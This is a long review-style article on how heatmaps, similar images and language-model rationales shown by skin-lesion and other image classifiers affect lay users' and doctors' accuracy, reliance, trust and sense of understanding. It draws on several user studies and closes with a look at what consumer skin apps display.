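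For tasks about the image, the review found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help people classify either easy or difficult pictures. The few apparent successes came mostly from comparisons with random guessing. *HIVE*, for example, made this comparison after hiding the class names, which left people with little to use except the explanations. Learning is an exception, since in two studies people who saw heatmaps as feedback while practising fine distinctions did better on a later test.

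The effect of heatmaps also depends on whether the model is right. They tend to be more useful for judging the model when it is wrong, because a patch in a strange place reveals the mistake, but they help people judge the image only when the model is right, because the patch then directs them to something relevant. There are exceptions, especially when the heatmaps for right and wrong labels look almost the same, as they did for the foxes.

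The woman with the phone wants to know whether the mole in the image is dangerous. Based on Müller's evidence, a heatmap is most likely to help her if the app is right, which she does not know in advance. If the app is wrong, she would have to switch from judging the mole to judging the model, and notice that the highlighted patch is in a suspicious place. A highlighted patch on the mole itself would not give her that clue.

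The review found that the quality of heatmaps had surprisingly little influence. In one study, people who estimated ages from photographs of faces were as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. They probably already knew where to look and had trouble estimating an age from the wrinkles they saw.

Six studies in the review combined heatmaps with information about what the model detected in the highlighted area, such as similar images or scores for named concepts. In all six, people did better with the combination than with an ordinary heatmap.

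## Experiments on decisions people make with heatmaps or rationales

A written reason can name the feature that a heatmap only locates, so it might help people more when they have to judge the image itself. Xu and colleagues tested this on their 623 lay users by comparing four displays. Text raised people's accuracy most when the classifier was right and lowered it most when the classifier was wrong.

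### How the mole experiment worked

In spring 2024, Xu and colleagues recruited people with no medical background through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants were 33 years old on average. Everyone first read a short introduction to melanoma, including the ABCDE checklist, and practised on two examples with feedback. They were probably better prepared than most people who open a skin app.

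Each person then judged 12 photographs from a pool of 82 as melanoma or nevus. Half of the pool showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. The researchers gave each person ten correct labels and two wrong ones to roughly match the classifier's performance in their own tests.

Each participant saw one of four displays in one of two orders, both assigned at random. Each display paired the classifier's label with a confidence figure (the bare prediction), a heatmap, three similar images, or text from GPT-4V. In the human-first order, participants judged each mole unaided, then saw the classifier's advice and judged the mole again. In the AI-first order, they judged each mole with the advice shown alongside the photograph, then judged the mole again after the advice disappeared.

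This made eight groups of roughly 78 people. Only the human-first groups, about half of the participants, answered before seeing any advice, so the before-and-after changes below appear to come from them.

### Gains and losses with each display

Advice raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

| Display | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All 12 photographs |
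|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Nearly all of the overall gain came from harmless moles, which people labelled correctly 11.1 points more often with advice. The gain for melanomas was 0.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The advice reduced false alarms but didn't noticeably help people catch more cancers, although a missed cancer is the more dangerous mistake.

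These figures come from a December 2025 preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026. Two accounts of the published version agree with the preprint, but neither gives figures for heatmaps. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives a gain of about 13 per cent and a loss of about 21 per cent for text. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives a gain of 13.4 per cent and a loss of 21.1 per cent for text, and a loss of 14.6 per cent for the bare prediction.

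### Which differences are statistically reliable

All four displays reliably improved overall accuracy, and people did reliably worse when the classifier was wrong. The differences between displays are much less certain. Xu and colleagues estimated them with a statistical model that adjusts for age, gender, experience of skin disease and similar factors, so the estimates differ slightly from the raw changes above. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two displays had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

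| Comparison | Difference in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Text and bare prediction, classifier right | +5.1 | 0.183 |
| Text and bare prediction, classifier wrong | −6.2 | 0.108 |
| Text and bare prediction, gap between right and wrong | 11.3 | 0.032 |
| Grad-CAM and bare prediction, classifier right | +1.0 | 0.803 |
| Grad-CAM and bare prediction, gap between right and wrong | 1.6 | 0.778 |
| Text and Grad-CAM, classifier right | +4.1 | 0.308 |
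| Text and Grad-CAM, classifier wrong | −5.6 | 0.160 |

The gap between the extra gain and the extra loss from text is significant, though neither is significant alone. With text, people's accuracy followed the classifier's more closely. A second analysis of the gap gave a p-value of 0.035. This is only moderate evidence, because the study made many comparisons and a few values just below 0.05 could easily arise by chance. Across all 12 photographs, the advantage of text over the bare prediction was 2.9 points in the model, which was not significant (p = 0.102).

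Grad-CAM had no detectable effect beyond that of the bare prediction. An effect could still exist, since the plausible range when the classifier was right ran from 7 points worse to 9 points better. The results also don't show that heatmaps are safer than text, because the direct comparisons between the two were not significant. A group of 78 people judging two wrong labels each gives only about 156 judgements, too few to detect differences of five or six points with confidence.

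### How accurate the classifier must be for text to pay off

Text can raise average accuracy while causing more over-reliance, because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If a is the share of labels that are right, the raw changes give

- net gain with text = 13.4 × a − 21.1 × (1 − a)
- net gain with the bare prediction = 8.6 × a − 14.6 × (1 − a)

With a at 83.3 per cent, text gains about 7.7 points and the bare prediction about 4.7, in line with the reported totals.

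A rough break-even accuracy can be estimated from Xu and colleagues' figures, although they did not calculate one. Compared with the bare prediction, text improves decisions by 4.8 points when the classifier is right and worsens them by 6.5 when it is wrong. For a classifier with accuracy a, these effects balance when 4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a), so a = 6.5 / 11.3, or roughly 58 per cent. If the effects stayed constant, text would produce better average decisions than the bare prediction for any classifier more accurate than that.

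By the same calculation, a classifier that is right 58 per cent of the time would make people slightly less accurate than they are unaided, with or without text. Predictions with text improve on unaided judgement once the classifier is right about 61 per cent of the time, and predictions alone do so at about 63 per cent. So whenever showing the label improves on unaided judgement, with or without text, showing it with text gives the higher average accuracy.

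That conclusion depends on the effects staying constant, which they probably would not, since people who kept noticing mistakes might stop following the advice. Also, neither of the two differences used to calculate the break-even point is statistically significant on its own, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 58 per cent.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Over 12 photographs, text adds 10 × 4.8 = 48 points of gain and 2 × 6.5 = 13 points of loss, so the bare prediction would be better if each extra mistake did more than 3.7 times as much harm as each extra correct answer did good. Missing a melanoma could easily do that much more harm than avoiding a false alarm does good, though some of the extra mistakes would be false alarms. The balance would also be different outside the experiment, where far fewer than half of the moles people photograph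 are melanomas.

### Why vague text persuaded people

GPT-4V was prompted to justify the classifier's label, so the text beside each mole image always supported that label, but a reader could easily mistake the text for a second opinion.

A second opinion is valuable when it is independent. Suppose an app that is right 83.3 per cent of the time labels a mole, and a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time examines it independently and agrees. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the label is correct rises to about 95 per cent. If the second opinion comes from a language model that would have agreed with any label, the chance stays at 83.3 per cent.

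Xu and colleagues checked whether better explanations had more influence. They counted an explanation as good if the three dermatologists' ratings averaged at least 3 out of 5, both for accuracy and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the label was right but the explanation was poor, text raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps and about 9 points more than similar images. Poor text was thus more persuasive than poor heatmaps or images. When the label was right and the explanation was good, the displays did not differ significantly. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the study, makes the stronger claim that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

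When the label was wrong, good explanations did more harm than poor ones. Accuracy was 12 points lower with text that the dermatologists had rated as good than with similarly rated heatmaps (p = 0.033), while the difference for poor explanations was small and not significant. Observations about a mole can seem sound and still support the wrong diagnosis, so text that dermatologists rate more highly may not be safer.

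Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it is easy to take in. People have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar images, whereas a paragraph links a feature directly to a conclusion. Naming the feature may also change what people see, so that someone who has just read "irregular border" finds an ambiguous border irregular. The experiment did not test either idea separately.

The tutorial may have contributed too. GPT-4V's text followed the ABCDE checklist that participants had learned minutes earlier, so it would have sounded like a correct application of the lesson. Vague statements are also hard to refute. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so a reader who checks for asymmetry will nearly always find some and may count it as confirmation.

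When the classifier was wrong, textual rationales also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of their accuracy. People who had been misled were therefore less likely to doubt the result and perhaps see a doctor anyway.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to ask people for their own answer first. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people think about the evidence before they see the AI's recommendation. Someone who has already judged a mole harmless has a reason to look again if the app then classifies it as melanoma.

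The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in the mole experiment, where the human-first and AI-first groups ended up within 0.5 points of each other (p = 0.650). Accuracy in the AI-first groups hardly changed when participants judged the same moles again without the advice. Either the advice still influenced them, or they saw no reason to reconsider.

Xu and colleagues also counted the participants who answered incorrectly on both of the moles that the classifier had mislabelled, and called them deferential. Their share was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice was shown first, but the difference was not significant for any of the four displays (p between 0.067 and 0.170), so the results support only a tendency towards greater deference. The preprint's summary nevertheless states that advice shown first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and both Zewe and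 Columbia DBMI report greater deference as a finding.

The measure of deference is also crude. A person who ignored the classifier and judged half of such difficult moles correctly would still get both wrong, and so count as deferential, a quarter of the time. Deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice, at 65.8 per cent compared with 72.5 per cent for the others. Xu and colleagues may well be right to conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, but part of the difference follows from the definition, since people who are worse at judging moles will more often get both wrong.

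Judging first is still a sensible precaution because it didn't reduce accuracy, but it isn't strong protection. If the before-and-after changes come from the human-first groups, then the 21.1-point loss with text occurred among people who had already given an answer, many of whom had judged the mole correctly and changed their minds after reading the paragraph.

### Physicians on a different and harder task

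Xu and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who are not lay users. They concluded that physicians resist wrong advice, even when it comes with a written rationale. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display.

However, the two groups did different tasks. Lay users chose between two labels, so they would have been right half the time by guessing. The physicians saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with software suggesting names from a list of 445 diseases. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. With AI advice that was right in about 79 per cent of cases, this rose by 21.5 percentage points.

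The physicians' steady accuracy is weaker evidence that they resisted the AI's bad advice than it appears. Their own diagnoses were nearly always wrong to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

A fairer comparison is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). Expertise seems to reduce deference, but by much less than the contrast between lay users and physicians suggests.

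Text was the least helpful display for physicians. It raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant, as Digital Health Insights also notes. Text brought physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy, whereas it did the opposite for lay users when the classifier was wrong. Physicians may become less sure when a stated reason contradicts what they know.

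Specialists may benefit more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists and scored each by averaging their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions. The mean score was 79.9 per cent with AI predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when the dermatologists also saw explanations. The gain was significant, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

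### Text and heatmaps together

None of the lay users in the mole experiment saw text and a heatmap together. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested the combination with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. These participants again had medical knowledge that lay users lack.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the prediction alone, or the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, text, or both. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants believed they were using four AI models, but all four displays used the same classifier. A generator trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the text from the suggested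 finding and the classifier's internal summary of the image. It therefore had more access to the classifier's decision than GPT-4V had in the mole experiment.

Accuracy across all the X-rays was about the same for the four displays. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were significantly less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap (by 6.2 points) and those who saw both (by 7.3 points). Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when they saw only text, and an average of 63.8 per cent with the other displays. Text alone therefore increased over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it.

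Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate each explanation's factual correctness, which is separate from its faithfulness to the model. Explanations helped when they were largely correct and the suggestion was right, or when they were largely incorrect and the suggestion was wrong, since the flaws in the explanation revealed the mistake. In these cases, accuracy was 7.1 points higher with text and heatmap together than with text alone, and 4.5 points higher than with a heatmap alone.

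In the other two situations, explanations did harm. When the AI was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. Heatmaps also lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality did not match that of the suggestion. Adding a heatmap to the text did not completely remove the danger of misleading people, and developers can't ensure that wrong labels come with visibly bad explanations.

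A heatmap probably helped doctors because they could check the text against it. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the heatmap highlights the shoulder, a doctor has reason to suspect a mistake. A lay user might also notice such an obvious mismatch, but with a mole, the text and the heatmap will often both point to the mole, so there would be no such mismatch to notice. It is not yet known whether showing both protects lay users.

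### Text written to be persuasive

If fluent text misleads people by being persuasive, text written to persuade should mislead them more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The task used tables of facts about a person instead of images, and participants decided either whether the person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class.

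The language model GPT-4o supplied a prediction in all four conditions. In three of them it also gave an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The predictions were correct about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the wording of the prompt. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, accuracy was about the same in all four conditions, although they had expected persuasive text to lower it. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Reliance did not rise further with more persuasive text and levelled off with the extreme version, whose exaggerated language may have put people off.

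With the prediction alone, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and the increase for wrong predictions was at least as large as for right ones, which is probably why accuracy stayed the same. This comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs confirming, but the mole experiment showed the same pattern. The losses were milder here, perhaps because feedback after each decision reminded people that the AI made mistakes. An app user who photographs a mole gets no such feedback until a doctor has looked at it.

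In the experiment, even a plain, neutral explanation increased reliance, which suggests that pushy wording is not the main danger. Telling a language model to use a modest tone may therefore not solve the problem.

### Reasons that people can check

Warren and colleagues found a case in which text did not increase over-reliance. They asked 208 non-experts to assess eight factual claims with the help of an AI system. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it had taken to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on which the verdict was based. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

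One group also read reasons for the verdict, a second read reasons why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

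The differences between the groups were not significant. People in all three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Some used the text to find mistakes, and one participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Warren and colleagues attribute this to the documents, which 64 per cent of participants opened in full for every claim. In the windmill example, the text quoted a passage stating that a turbine on a good site could, within three years, generate as much energy as it took to build. Any reader could open the document to check whether the passage was there and what it meant. The woman with the phone can also see her evidence, but she can't tell by looking whether a border is irregular enough to matter.

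The experiment cannot show whether the documents prevented over-reliance, because every group had them. Participants in the fact-checking task could also choose to do more research, while the lay users in the mole experiment had to choose between melanoma and nevus. A real app user could see a doctor instead of trusting either answer, so the fact-checking task may be closer to real life in this respect.

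Explanations made people less likely to check the evidence, even though it was only a click away. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the groups that read an explanation. This did no measurable harm here, but it suggests that some people accept a written reason instead of looking at the evidence themselves.

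## What people say they understand and trust

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation helped. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the model works", vote for the display they prefer, or talk to an interviewer. The answers matter to developers because people may ignore a display that confuses them. Interviews can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure.

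However, a rating of understanding measures how well people feel they understand. The woman with the phone might read the paragraph about asymmetry, border and colour and sincerely say she understands how the app works. A researcher could test this by asking her whether the app would still return "melanoma" if she washed off the violet ink. She would probably say yes, because the paragraph is about the border, and she would be wrong. She might also misjudge which of the app's mistakes to correct, since nothing she read would make her suspect the ink.

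Trust ratings have a similar weakness. An explanation that raises the average rating helps only if people place the extra trust in correct labels. In the mole experiment, according to Columbia DBMI, persuasive text made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was accurate.

### Adding text to explanation graphics

Truss and colleagues asked 128 people recruited online to rate seven explanation graphics. One was the heatmap of a circuit board for which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an explanation. Most of the others were charts showing which facts counted in a prediction, such as a person's credit risk. Everyone rated every graphic twice, once with the language model's text and once without, and half saw the versions with text first. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model being explained and how much they trusted its prediction.

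With text, average understanding rose by 0.35 points to 3.96, and average trust rose by 0.26 points to 4.01. Understanding rose most for the heatmap, by 0.53 points from a low 3.37. But the differences between the seven graphics could be due to chance (p = 0.431), so this doesn't show that text helps heatmaps more than charts.

The heatmap's text also ended by reporting that heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent in an earlier study. Truss and colleagues repeated their analysis without the two graphics whose texts included favourable figures like these, and the gains shrank only slightly, to about 0.31 for understanding and 0.21 for trust. The favourable figures therefore can't explain the overall result, but they may account for some of the heatmap's 0.53.

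The study did not measure actual understanding, because nobody in it had to predict an output, find an error or answer a question about the model. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

The time people spent on each page is a reason to want such checks. The heatmap's text is about 200 words long, which takes most readers more than half a minute to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including time to enter ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds on the page without text. Many participants therefore can't have read the whole explanation carefully, yet average understanding rose by half a point. They may have picked out the most useful sentence, which explains that yellow marks the regions with a strong influence on the assessment, or the sight of an orderly explanation may have been enough. In an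 earlier run with 63 other people and text from GPT-4o, the median time on the heatmap page was 31.6 seconds with text and 14.7 seconds without, but the overall gains were only slightly larger than in the main study.

The study had no control group that saw text of the same length and layout but with no information about the model, such as a few paragraphs saying that the AI had examined the board carefully and highlighted the relevant areas. Such a group could help separate these possibilities. If its ratings rose just as much, the content of the real explanations would not explain the increase. Truss and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, which gives some reason to expect that empty explanations would impress people too.

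In the researchers' statistical model, the gain in felt understanding accounted for 0.24 points of the increase in trust, which was nearly all of it. The text may have helped people understand the classifier and therefore trust it more. Truss and colleagues point out that logical-sounding text could also produce an illusion of understanding. They cite a 2021 paper by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do, often until someone asks them to explain it. The ratings fit either account, and participants might also have rated both understanding and trust higher simply because they liked the page better.

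The evidence that text increases trust is weaker than it appears from the headline figure. In the first half of the session, each person saw the graphics either with text or without it. When Truss and colleagues compared people on this half alone, understanding was still 0.35 points higher with text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.400). This comparison uses half the data and is much less precise, so it doesn't rule out a real effect. But the evidence for a gain in trust therefore comes from people who had seen both versions and could easily guess which one the researchers hoped they would prefer.

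The effect also varied widely between people. About 56 per cent of participants reported better understanding with text, 19 per cent no change and 26 per cent worse understanding. The group was not a typical lay audience, since 59 per cent said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly. People who used such tools less often gained more, so lay users might report larger gains.

### Telling people about a model's limitations

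A trust rating is more informative if researchers can compare it with how accurate the model was. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, made this comparison with 418 people in the United Kingdom, balanced by age, sex and region. Each person assessed a classifier's predictions for 15 skin lesions. The screen showed the photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a heatmap and a reliability score, which was low if the photograph was unlike the training images. The heatmap came from Integrated Gradients, not Grad-CAM. Everyone saw it, so the study can't show what effect it had.

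Participants first learned the ABCDE checklist, the classifier's overall accuracy and how to read the screen. They then received one of five introductions, assigned at random:

- The low-information group saw no example predictions.
- The positive-examples group saw two predictions about which the model was confident.
- The negative-examples group saw two about which it was unconfident.
- The full-disclosure group saw one of each.
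- The limitations group saw one of each, and also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the scores and the heatmap, although the lesion was the same.

For every lesion, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Before and after the task, they also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system. The tenth of participants who estimated the model's accuracy best could earn a bonus, which gave people a reason to think about their slider ratings without rewarding high or low trust.

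Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the model's performance. In simplified form,

calibration error = | average rating − percentage of predictions that were right |

If the model was right about 11 of a person's 15 lesions (73 per cent), an average trust rating of 65 would give an error of 8 points. The researchers repeated the calculation with other benchmarks, such as the model's overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it found.

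A good score on this measure shows that someone's average trust is about right, but not that they can tell right predictions from wrong ones. A person who set every slider to 73 would have an error of almost zero in this example, despite trusting the four wrong predictions as much as the 11 right ones. The woman with one mole needs to know whether to trust one prediction, so a well-judged average would help her less than it would help someone who used the app every day.

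Disclosing the model's limitations raised trust. Ratings for individual predictions averaged about 73 out of 100 in the limitations group and 67 in the low-information group, and estimates of accuracy were also about 6 points higher. A developer who adds such a warning to make users more cautious might therefore make them less cautious. People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or they may have trusted the system more because they had received more information of any kind. Either explanation fits the results, because the limitations group did not differ reliably from the full-disclosure group, which had seen everything except the altered photographs. It also made no difference whether people saw confident or unconfident examples.

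Whether higher trust is better calibrated depends on how good the model is. Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six benchmarks. Calibration differed reliably between the limitations and low-information groups on three of them, and for estimated accuracy it differed on four. On the questionnaire, the difference between the two groups disappeared after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics such as a general tendency to trust AI. The researchers had expected disclosure to produce the best calibration and consider this partly confirmed, and the results don't support a stronger conclusion.

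The lesions that people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 lesions, and the model's accuracy differed between sets. The choice of set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration for trust, while the introductions added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the sets could explain much of this variation even if nobody noticed a difference. If everybody always gave a trust rating of 70, the error would be 3 points for a set in which the model was right 73 per cent of the time and 17 points for one in which it was right 53 per cent, and the sets would explain all of the variation in calibration. The variation in the trust ratings themselves is a better guide to what people noticed, and the sets explained only 6.4 per cent of it.

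The researchers also expected calibration to improve with experience, but they found no evidence that it did over the 15 cases. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, a decline that was no longer significant once they accounted for the introductions. They could not reliably estimate how calibration itself changed over time, so they may have missed some learning.

Participants could compare the scores with the heatmap and the checklist, though they had little to learn from because nobody told them the true diagnoses. Most users of a skin app would be in the same position. After photographing 15 moles, the woman would know what the app's screens usually look like, but she wouldn't know how often the app is right.

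Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, but the participants apparently did not. When people say they trust a prediction, they may mostly mean that they think it is correct.

### Preferring the format that works worse

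The ratings in the studies by Truss and Ventura don't measure whether people made better decisions. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured satisfaction and performance in the same experiment and found that they moved in opposite directions.

The 204 participants solved either verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when someone could have gone to the park, or visual puzzles, in which they completed a pattern of shapes. They first answered each puzzle alone, then read a rationale written by a language model and could change their answer. One group saw the rationales as ordinary text with headings and bullet points. Another saw the same content as a graph, with each step in a box and lines showing which steps supported or contradicted others. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

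The table shows the effect of the graph compared with text. The researchers counted an error as corrected if someone rejected the rationale's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected (percentage points) | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Satisfaction (rating points) | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Mental effort (rating points) | +0.53 | +0.94 |

People did better with the graph on verbal puzzles but liked it less, and the reverse was true on visual puzzles. A company that chose the format by asking its users which they liked would have picked the less effective one both times. In the comparison of heatmap methods by Kares and colleagues, satisfaction was uninformative rather than misleading.

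Participants' comments suggest why a useful explanation can be unpopular. The graph broke verbal reasoning into steps that people could check one at a time, which made mistakes easier to find, but finding them was discouraging. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and then stopped trusting the AI to give a correct answer. Exposing errors is one purpose of an explanation, but it may also have contributed to low satisfaction.

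For visual puzzles, participants praised the graph for breaking complex patterns into simple parts. But they had to check each statement against the picture, and the graph did not show them where to look. They also rejected correct answers 18.6 percentage points more often, so the graph did not simply make them too trusting. More than a quarter of those who read ordinary text with visual puzzles asked for markings on the picture. This gives some support for showing people a heatmap together with a textual rationale, but Wang and colleagues tested neither heatmaps nor image classifiers, and the requests are again evidence only of what people think would help.

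### How people misread heatmaps

In think-aloud studies, participants describe what they are looking at and what they conclude from it. This can reveal what goes wrong between seeing a heatmap and forming a judgement. Zhang and colleagues ran such a study with ten people without clinical training, who looked at photographs of skin lesions overlaid with a Grad-CAM heatmap or one of several kinds of line drawing. After a short tutorial on asymmetry, border, colour and diameter, the participants decided which signs were present and whether the lesion was a melanoma.

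Some participants treated the overlay as a picture of the lesion. One complained that the heatmap was "too blurred, I can't see the true border". The soft edge of a Grad-CAM patch does not show the edge of the mole, but someone who has just learned that melanomas often have irregular borders has good reason to look for one there. In another version, which greyed out the less important parts of the photograph, the same person mistook the shading for uneven colour in the lesion. Uneven colour is a warning sign, so this mistake could cause a user false alarm.

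Line drawings caused similar mistakes, so the problem is not limited to heatmaps. One participant took a line drawn across the middle of a lesion as a possible sign of asymmetry. People looking for signs of disease may mistake any mark on the photograph for one.

In a separate study of facial expressions, 19 people thought aloud about photographs and the same kinds of displays. One said, "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth highlighted by the AI". The participant had already formed an opinion and took the heatmap as confirmation. The highlighting showed that the mouth had influenced the output, but many expressions involve the mouth, so it was weak evidence for any one of them. A woman who fears that her mole is a melanoma could likewise take a red patch over it as confirmation, although the patch could equally appear with the label "nevus".

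Zhang and colleagues also tested how quickly 176 people could recognise the expression in each display, which appeared for a sixth of a second or less. People did worst with heatmaps, the only display on which they did not improve when they had slightly longer to look. These results agree with the complaints. However, the heatmaps appeared without the photograph underneath, which is not how an app would show them, and the researchers were comparing heatmaps with their own sketching method.

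A study of ten people can show that a misreading occurs, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited the ten, aged 23 to 34, through university mailing lists and personal contacts, so older or less educated users might make other mistakes. The skin study also did not report how often participants reached the right diagnosis with each display.

### What people ask for

The participants in the skin study wanted help applying the checklist to the mole, more than an account of how the classifier works. One, looking at a plain photograph, could not judge whether the diameter counted as large "without a threshold". A heatmap doesn't provide one, and neither does a sentence such as "the diameter is large", unless it includes the measurement and the usual limit of 6 millimetres. Others liked line drawings because they made the border easier to see.

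Kim and colleagues interviewed users of the bird-identification app Merlin, who also wanted practical help, such as advice on improving a photograph. If its developers had tested which changes help, an app could give this advice without explaining how it works, for instance by telling the user to move closer or to wait until the bird turns its head.

Patients may also value counterfactual ("what if") explanations, such as "If the border had been smooth, the app would have returned 'nevus'." *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article about a study that used clinical scenarios, reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-in patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

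This preference makes sense because a counterfactual explanation tells lay users what would change the result, which is one thing they are likely to want to know. But the patients rated their satisfaction, and an explanation can be satisfying without being true of the classifier. A developer has to alter the photograph and run the classifier again to find out whether a smooth border would have changed the label. A language model could write the same explanation without anyone running that test, and a patient couldn't tell the difference.

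## What consumer products show and what the law requires

Outside an experiment, a person who photographs a mole with a skin app sees whatever the developer has chosen to show. European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but few of them apply to private users of these apps.

### What skin apps and assistants display

The simplest display is a risk rating with no reasons. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, a pilot study with 50 patients, tested an app that rates a skin lesion as low or high risk. Another app, Tibot, ranks likely diagnoses. Google Lens, a general image-search tool, shows a grid of similar-looking pictures from the web when given a photograph of skin. A multimodal assistant replies in prose, often giving a label and reasons together.

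None of these products has a heatmap as its main output. The heatmap screen that Ventura and colleagues showed to lay people came from SkinSplain, a research framework. These examples are too few to establish how common heatmaps are on the market, but lay users probably see ratings, lists, pictures and text far more often.

Users may also lack the basic facts they need to judge an app. In 2024, Wongvibulsin, Yan and colleagues reviewed dermatology apps with AI features. According to Ventura and colleagues, the review found that the apps had limited validation and were not consistently transparent about their evidence and regulatory status.

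A rating alone can change people's plans. In the pilot study, the app gave a low-risk rating to 28 of 35 patients with benign lesions, and 15 of those 28 said they would now stay at home and cancel their GP appointment. It gave a high-risk rating to nine of ten patients with malignant or premalignant lesions. Since everyone saw the same kind of rating, the study can't show whether a heatmap or a written explanation would have led more or fewer people to cancel. The cancellations were stated intentions, and only 22 of the 50 patients managed to use the app without help.

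A list of diagnoses is more likely than a single suggestion to contain the right answer, but it leaves the final choice to the user, so it helps only if they can pick the right one. In *Analyzing the Predictability of an Artificial Intelligence App (Tibot)*, a study of 600 patients, the app's first suggestion was correct 80.6 per cent of the time, and its first three included the correct diagnosis 96.1 per cent of the time.

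### How well people choose from a list

Sayres and Liu's team at Google tested this in an experiment, which they describe in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (2026) and which was published in full in *JAMA Dermatology*. The 2,345 participants lived in the United States and had looked for information about a skin concern in the previous year, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). They saw photographs and medical histories of other people's skin conditions and imagined the cases were their own. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the photographs came from 127 patients of an online dermatology service.

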